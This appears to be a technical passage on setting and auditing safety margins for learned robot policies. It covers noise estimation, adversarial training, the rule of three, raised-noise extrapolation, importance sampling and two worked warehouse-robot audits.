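The noise level is hard to know while the robot works. Suppose the robot estimates it from its last 20 errors and the noise suddenly doubles from 1 to 2. After five actions at the new level, the estimate has typically risen only to 1.32, and the policy crosses into the penalty region on 2.4 per cent of actions. After ten, the estimate is 1.58 and the rate is 1.0 per cent. An estimate from fewer errors would respond faster, but it would vary more by chance and so require a larger margin. If a sensor can detect the cause of the noise, such as a wet floor,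 the robot can widen its margin before making any errors.

The last remedy trains the policy against an adversary, a second program that disturbs the actions so as to reduce the reward. Tessler and co-authors proposed two versions in 2019. In one of them, the adversary adds a disturbance to each action. For the last row of the table, the adversary may shift the aim by up to one unit in either direction before the random error occurs. Pushing the agent away from the edge reduces its gain, while pushing it closer causes more crossings. The agent's best margin is the one where both pushes do equal harm:

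$$C(m-1)=C(m+1)$$

where $C(m)=km+L\,\Phi(-m/\sigma)$ is the average loss at a margin $m$. The answer is larger than 3.09 because margins that are too small lose more than margins that are too large. But the difference is only 0.38 units, and the policy still crosses on 4.1 per cent of actions if the noise doubles. A designer should therefore not assume that training against an adversary protects a policy against higher random noise. The adversary's strength is another setting to choose, and a stronger one makes the policy give up more ground in ordinary use.

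In the other version, the adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action completely. For a single action near a straight edge, this doesn't change the best margin, because the agent's aim doesn't affect what happens when the adversary takes over. It does affect the best margin when the agent moves step by step, because one hostile step is harmless if the cliff is two steps away. On the cliff grid, the adversary always steps towards the cliff, whereas a random action does so one time in four. The agent should therefore leave the edge once the adversary replaces about 0.19 per cent of its actions, compared with about 0.75 per cent for random exploration.

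## Measuring a trained policy's margin and correcting it

An engineer can check a finished policy by measuring the margin it keeps and comparing it with two calculated ones. The check takes a few hundred attempts and follows this order:

1. Freeze the policy and run it under the conditions of use. For every attempt near the edge, record the intended outcome, the executed outcome and the reward.
2. Estimate σ from those attempts.
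3. Calculate the reward-optimal margin from σ, the gain rate and the penalty, using the rewards that reach the learner.
4. Calculate the intended margin from σ and the accepted crossing rate.
5. Measure the observed margin, which is the average distance from the intended outcomes to the edge.
6. Compare the three margins.

The engineer should select attempts by where the policy aimed, not by where they landed. Suppose a policy with $\sigma=1$ aims 3.09 units from the edge, and the engineer keeps only the attempts that landed within 3 units of it. These are mostly overshoots, and their average distance from the edge is 2.2 units, so a sound policy appears to aim too close to the edge.

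σ has to come from the edge as well, since a robot that reaches further or moves faster there may be less accurate than in the rest of its work. If the errors do not average zero, the machine also needs calibration. An average error of 0.4 units towards the edge raises the crossing rate at a margin of 3.09 from 0.1 to 0.36 per cent.

An average margin doesn't show how much the margin varies between situations. A policy that aims 2 units from the edge in half of its situations and 4.2 units in the other half has an average margin of 3.1, but it crosses the edge on 1.1 per cent of attempts. The engineer should therefore compare margins separately for each type of situation.

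### Telling noise from a drifting aim

Some policies issue motor commands without specifying an intended endpoint, so the log contains only landing points. The spread of these points includes both execution noise and changes in the aim. Wolf and colleagues had this problem with eye movements and calculated two bounds on σ. The spread around the overall mean is an upper bound because it includes any drift in the aim. The spread around a short moving average is a lower bound because each landing point contributes to its own average, so the average follows part of the noise as well as the drift.

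The size of the second effect is easy to calculate if the errors are independent. Wolf and colleagues weighted neighbouring attempts by a bell curve with a standard deviation of one attempt, which gives each landing point 40 per cent of the weight in its own average. If the aim is steady, the spread around this average is only 70 per cent of the true σ. An engineer who knows that the aim moves slowly can correct the lower bound by dividing it by 0.70.

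Neither bound works well if the aim jumps. Wolf and colleagues excluded one person from the calculation because alternating between the two ends of the bar made that person's spread unrealistically large. Plotting the landing points in time order would reveal such a pattern.

The overall spread predicts how often the present policy crosses into the penalty region, because a wandering aim causes crossings just as noise does. The noise alone gives the margin the policy would need if the engineer could stop the aim from wandering. For the eye movements, the two bounds put the best aim between 0.69° and 1.10° from the penalty region, so an observed margin inside that range would not have been evidence of a mistake.

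### The sweep test

An engineer needs more than one audit to see how a learner responds to changes in the noise or the penalty. The engineer trains new policies at several noise levels and penalties, measures each policy's margin, and fits a straight line to the measured margins as a function of the calculated ones. A line through the origin with a slope of 1 means the learner finds the best margin every time. A slope below 1 means it adjusts its margin too little, as some people did in the touch-screen task. The table gives an invented example with $k=1$.

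| Noise σ | Penalty L | Calculated margin | Measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.72 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 297 | 3.09 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.89 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 297 | 5.71 | 4.3 |

The slope is 0.60. In the first row the policy is 0.2 units too close to the penalty region, and an engineer who tested only that setting might accept the policy. In the last row it is 1.4 units too close and crosses into the region on 1.6 per cent of attempts instead of 0.21 per cent.

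Comparing pairs of rows helps to find the cause. When the noise or the penalty changes, this learner adjusts its margin by only about 60 per cent of the right amount. If the training software clipped the penalty, the margin would grow with the noise but not with the penalty. If it stored executed actions instead of intended ones, the margin would not change with execution noise. A slope of 1 with every margin too small by the same amount suggests a misplaced edge.

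The engineer should train several policies for each combination, because runs with identical settings can end at different margins. The engineer should also know the noise levels exactly. If the calculated margins in the table contained random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect learner would show a slope of about 0.86. A simulator avoids this problem because the engineer sets the noise.

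### How many clean trials are enough

A short count of crossings reveals little about rare events, although counting seems the most direct test. A policy that crosses on 1 per cent of attempts has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a crossing, so a count of zero does not show that the policy never crosses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make this point ("zero is not a rate") in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*.

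A clean test does give an upper limit. If the crossing rate is $p$, the chance of no crossing in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for side effects that a trial did not detect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below 0.1 per cent, an engineer needs about 3,000 clean trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a formula that works for other confidence levels too. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test needs about 4,600 trials.

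Reichherzer and colleagues cite a test in which a version of OpenAI's language model o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the $3/n$ rule puts the misgrading rate below about 0.11 per cent. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, so the true rate could be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the limit to label a side effect's frequency can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is.

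The same work notes that the rule applies to subgroups. If an engineer spreads 3,000 clean trials evenly over ten corners of a workspace, each corner has only 300, and the upper limit on the crossing rate in any one corner is 1 per cent. If the sensor misses half of all crossings, 3,000 clean trials show only that the rate is below 0.2 per cent. Steps within one run are not independent trials, because one bad approach to the edge can affect many steps.

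Requiring a test with no crossings also rejects many good policies. The engineer can instead allow a few crossings and run more trials, provided the number of crossings allowed is fixed in advance. Each row of the table gives a test that confirms a crossing rate below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

| Crossings allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a policy with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
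|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

A policy would need a true failure rate of about 0.0035 per cent to pass the 3,000-trial test nine times in ten. Estimating a failure rate takes even more trials than confirming that it is below a limit. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, testers would need about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

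### Calculating the rate from the spread

If the errors are Gaussian, the engineer can calculate the crossing rate from the margin and σ without waiting for crossings. The weakness of this shortcut is that a small error in σ becomes a large error in the rate. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, derive the multiplier for factories that estimate defect rates in the same way:

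$$A=\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

where $z$ is the margin in standard deviations. At 3.09 the multiplier is 10.4, so a σ that is 1 per cent too low makes the calculated rate about 10 per cent too low. At 4 standard deviations, a common requirement in manufacturing, the multiplier is 16.9.

The relative error of a σ estimated from $n$ measurements is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, or 5 per cent for 200 measurements. With that error, a true crossing rate of 0.1 per cent could easily be estimated as 0.06 or 0.16 per cent. Estimating the rate to within 10 per cent takes about 5,400 measured errors if the aim point is known, compared with about 100,000 trials if the engineer counts crossings instead.

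Jiang and Yang propose approving a process only if it passes with a cautious estimate of its quality. An engineer with 400 measured errors could do this by multiplying the measured σ by 1.06, which gives the upper end of its 95 per cent range. A limit of one crossing in a thousand then requires a margin of 3.28 times the measured σ instead of 3.09.

The multiplier, as they define it, falls when the tail thins out more slowly, although they also expect heavy tails to increase it. For Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, it stays below 3. Heavy tails are dangerous because the Gaussian formula gives the wrong rate even when the engineer knows σ exactly. At a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, the formula gives 0.1 per cent, but the rate for errors with this t distribution is 0.64 per cent.

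Counting the large errors is a partial check on the formula. Of 400 errors, about one should lie more than three standard deviations from the mean if the errors are Gaussian, and five or six if they follow the Student distribution. Finding four or more such errors would be a reason to distrust the formula.

### Testing at raised noise

Another way to save trials is to make crossings common in a test and calculate back to the normal rate. Bucher (2020), in *Time-Variant Structural Reliability Analysis*, describes two such methods for engineers who estimate how often a building or bridge will fail. In the first, the engineer multiplies the noise by a factor $s$ without retraining the policy, measures the crossing rate $p_s$ and converts it into a margin in standard deviations. For a straight edge and Gaussian noise, the margin at normal noise is exactly $s$ times as many standard deviations:

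$$z=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_s)$$

Suppose a test at doubled noise produces 61 crossings in 1,000 trials. That rate corresponds to a margin of 1.55 standard deviations, so the margin at normal noise is 3.09 standard deviations and the crossing rate is 0.1 per cent. This estimate of the crossing rate has a standard error of about 42 per cent. Counting crossings directly at normal noise would take 5,600 trials to reach the same precision.

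The engineer has to extrapolate the number of standard deviations rather than the crossing rate. At 1.5 times the normal noise, the same policy crosses on 2.0 per cent of attempts. A straight line through the logarithms of the crossing rates at the two raised noise levels would predict 0.63 per cent at normal noise, six times the true value.

The rule is only approximate for curved edges, so Bucher measures at several noise levels and fits a curve. In one of his tests, the true failure rate was about 3 in 10 million. Estimates from 1,000 simulated cases averaged within about 1 per cent of the correct number of standard deviations, but a single estimate was typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

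The method overestimated the failure rate of a simulated vibrating system, giving 13 in a million when a direct count of about 10 million cases gave 7 in a million. Bucher suspects that the system had several separate failure regions. A policy can have the same problem if there is a second edge behind it. With edges 3.09 units away on one side and 4 on the other, the true crossing rate at $\sigma=1$ is 0.103 per cent. At doubled noise the policy crosses the farther edge much more often, which raises the extrapolated rate to 0.29 per cent.

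Scaled sigma sampling, a related method from chip design, is meant for Gaussian noise, with or without the extremes cut off, according to *A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* (2023). Neither method suits errors with heavy tails. In a task with many steps, raising the noise may also take the robot into situations it would never meet in normal use.

### Reweighting the trials

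Bucher's second method, importance sampling, changes the errors in a simulator and corrects for the change with weights. If $f$ is the true density of the errors and $h$ the density used in the test, each crossing counts $f/h$ instead of 1:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f(\varepsilon_i)}{h(\varepsilon_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{attempt } i \text{ crosses}]$$

Bucher calculates that centring the errors on the edge, as in the earlier example of a learner with rare penalties, reduces the variance of the estimate 164-fold when the margin is three standard deviations. At a margin of 3.09 standard deviations, about half of the trials cross the edge, and each crossing is given a weight of at most 0.0084. With 500 trials, the standard error is 8 per cent of the estimated crossing rate, a precision that would take more than 140,000 trials by direct counting.

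Besides the true error distribution, the engineer needs test errors that can reach every place where a crossing can happen, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. In practice, the errors must reach those places often enough to appear in the sample. If a policy aims for the middle of a corridor and the engineer shifts all errors towards the left edge, the test will almost certainly miss the half of the crossings that happen on the right. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, where automatic methods easily overlook the third and then report a biased rate.

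*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) keeps the importance weights bounded by drawing some of the test errors from the true distribution. If one error in ten is drawn this way, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected crossing cannot dominate the result.

Long runs cause a different problem, because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If the engineer shifts the error by half a standard deviation at each of 100 steps, the weights typically vary by a factor of about 150 in either direction, and a few runs determine the estimate. Shifting the errors only on the steps closest to the edge is better.

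Engineers can apply both methods to the same trials. Reichherzer and colleagues did this for language models trained to avoid rare mistakes, such as writing code that leaks a secret through its running time. They shifted the trained model's output probabilities back to those of the original model and then far beyond, until the mistake became common. In one case, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. They then estimated the failure rate under normal conditions by extrapolation and by reweighting. Extrapolation assumes that the trend measured in the test continues down to those conditions, and reweighting assumes that the test produces every kind of failure that normal use does.

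For 37 of 41 targets, their estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Reweighting was more accurate for short pieces of code, where the mistake took a single form. For longer pieces, where it took several, extrapolation avoided the largest errors. In the example with two edges, however, reweighting does better than extrapolation, because 1,000 trials at doubled noise reach both edges and reweighting gives about the right rate. If the two estimates clearly disagree, at least one assumption is false.

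### Finding the fault

The engineer can compare the three measured margins to identify the likely cause. With 400 recorded attempts, measurements of two equal margins can differ by about 0.2 standard deviations by chance, so the engineer should ignore smaller differences.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Confirming test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed differs from reward-optimal, which equals intended | Learning | Restart training at the calculated aim point and see whether the aim stays there | If it stays, train longer; if it moves away, correct the update rule or calculate the aim from σ |
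| Observed equals reward-optimal, which differs from intended | Reward function | Retrain with a recalculated penalty and see whether the margin follows | Set the penalty to $k\sigma/\varphi(z)$ |
| All three agree, but crossings are too frequent | Noise estimate, its tail or the drawn edge | Measure σ again in use, count errors beyond 3σ and compare the drawn edge with the real one | Use the new σ or the measured tail, or move the edge |
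| Observed equals the best margin for the training noise, but not for the noise in use | Noise mismatch | Recalculate the reward-optimal margin with the training noise | Retrain with the noise in use |
| Observed equals intended, but reward-optimal differs | Learning and reward, with errors that cancel | Train longer and see whether the margin moves towards reward-optimal | Correct both together |
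| All three differ | Learning and reward | Run the first two tests | Correct both |

Errors that cancel are easy to miss because the crossing rate is right. Suppose $k=\sigma=1$ and the designer accepts one crossing in a thousand, so the intended margin is 3.09. The penalty is only 100, which makes the reward-optimal margin 2.72, but an early run of bad luck has left the policy at 3.1. If a colleague later improves the training, the policy moves to 2.72 and crosses more than three times as often. The colleague may blame the new training method, although the cause is that the penalty was too small.

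### An audit of a policy that is too close

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot pushes boxes towards the open edge of a shelf. Each millimetre closer to the edge earns 2 points, each fallen box loses 150 points, and the owner accepts one fall per thousand placements. The engineer records 400 placements near the edge, in which 13 boxes fall. The intended positions average 3.0 mm from the edge, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. The errors, measured as the differences between actual and intended positions, average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 mm.

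Noise and wandering together have a standard deviation of 1.62 mm, the square root of $1.5^2+0.6^2$. The engineer calculates the margins for noise alone and again for both.

| | Noise alone (σ = 1.5 mm) | Noise and wandering (1.62 mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed margin | 3.0 mm | 3.0 mm |
| Reward-optimal margin | 3.7 mm | 3.9 mm |
| Intended margin | 4.6 mm | 5.0 mm |
| Predicted falls in 400 placements | 9 | 13 |

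The prediction in the last column matches the count, and only one of the 400 errors exceeds three standard deviations, so the noise estimate looks sound. All three margins differ by more than chance would explain. A fault in the learning leaves the policy 0.7 to 0.9 mm closer to the edge than the margin that maximizes its reward. That margin is itself about 1 mm smaller than the owner wants because of a fault in the penalty.

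The engineer restarts training with the aim at 3.9 mm, and the aim moves back to 3.0 mm. The program limits the size of each update, which weakens its response to rare falls. Without the limit, the aim stays at 3.9 mm. Removing the limit alone would still leave a fall rate of 0.8 per cent, and raising the penalty alone would leave about 0.9 per cent if the learner still reached only 77 per cent of the best margin, so the engineer does both. Since the wandering will remain, the new penalty is $2\times1.62/0.00337$, or about 960 points, and the retrained policy should keep a margin of 5.0 mm.

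The engineer's conclusion depends on where they measure σ. Over the robot's whole task, including easy placements far from the edge, the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.9 mm. Using that figure, the engineer would have calculated a reward-optimal margin of 2.4 mm and an intended margin of 2.8 mm, and concluded that the robot was too cautious even though it was dropping 3 per cent of its boxes.

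### An audit of a policy that is too far away

A second robot has $k=\sigma=1$, a penalty of 297 and the same limit of one crossing in a thousand. It completes 3,000 trials without a crossing, which satisfies the rule of three. Its observed margin, calculated from the log of intended positions, is 6.3. The reward-optimal and intended margins are both 3.09, so the penalty is set correctly, but the policy stays more than twice as far from the edge as it should.

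The training records show that the exploration noise kept a standard deviation of 2 until the end of training. With the execution noise included, the total standard deviation is 2.24, for which the best margin is 6.3. The learner solved its training problem correctly, but the noise in that problem was too high. The engineer retrains the policy with the execution noise on and gradually reduces the exploration noise to zero. At the new margin of 3.09, the average reward rises by 2.9 points per action.

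The clean test could not have revealed this fault. A policy with a margin of 3.09 completes 3,000 trials without a crossing only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a margin of 4 and practically 100 per cent for a margin of 6.3. An owner who chose between these policies by counting crossings would therefore keep the one with the largest margin, which wastes the most ground.
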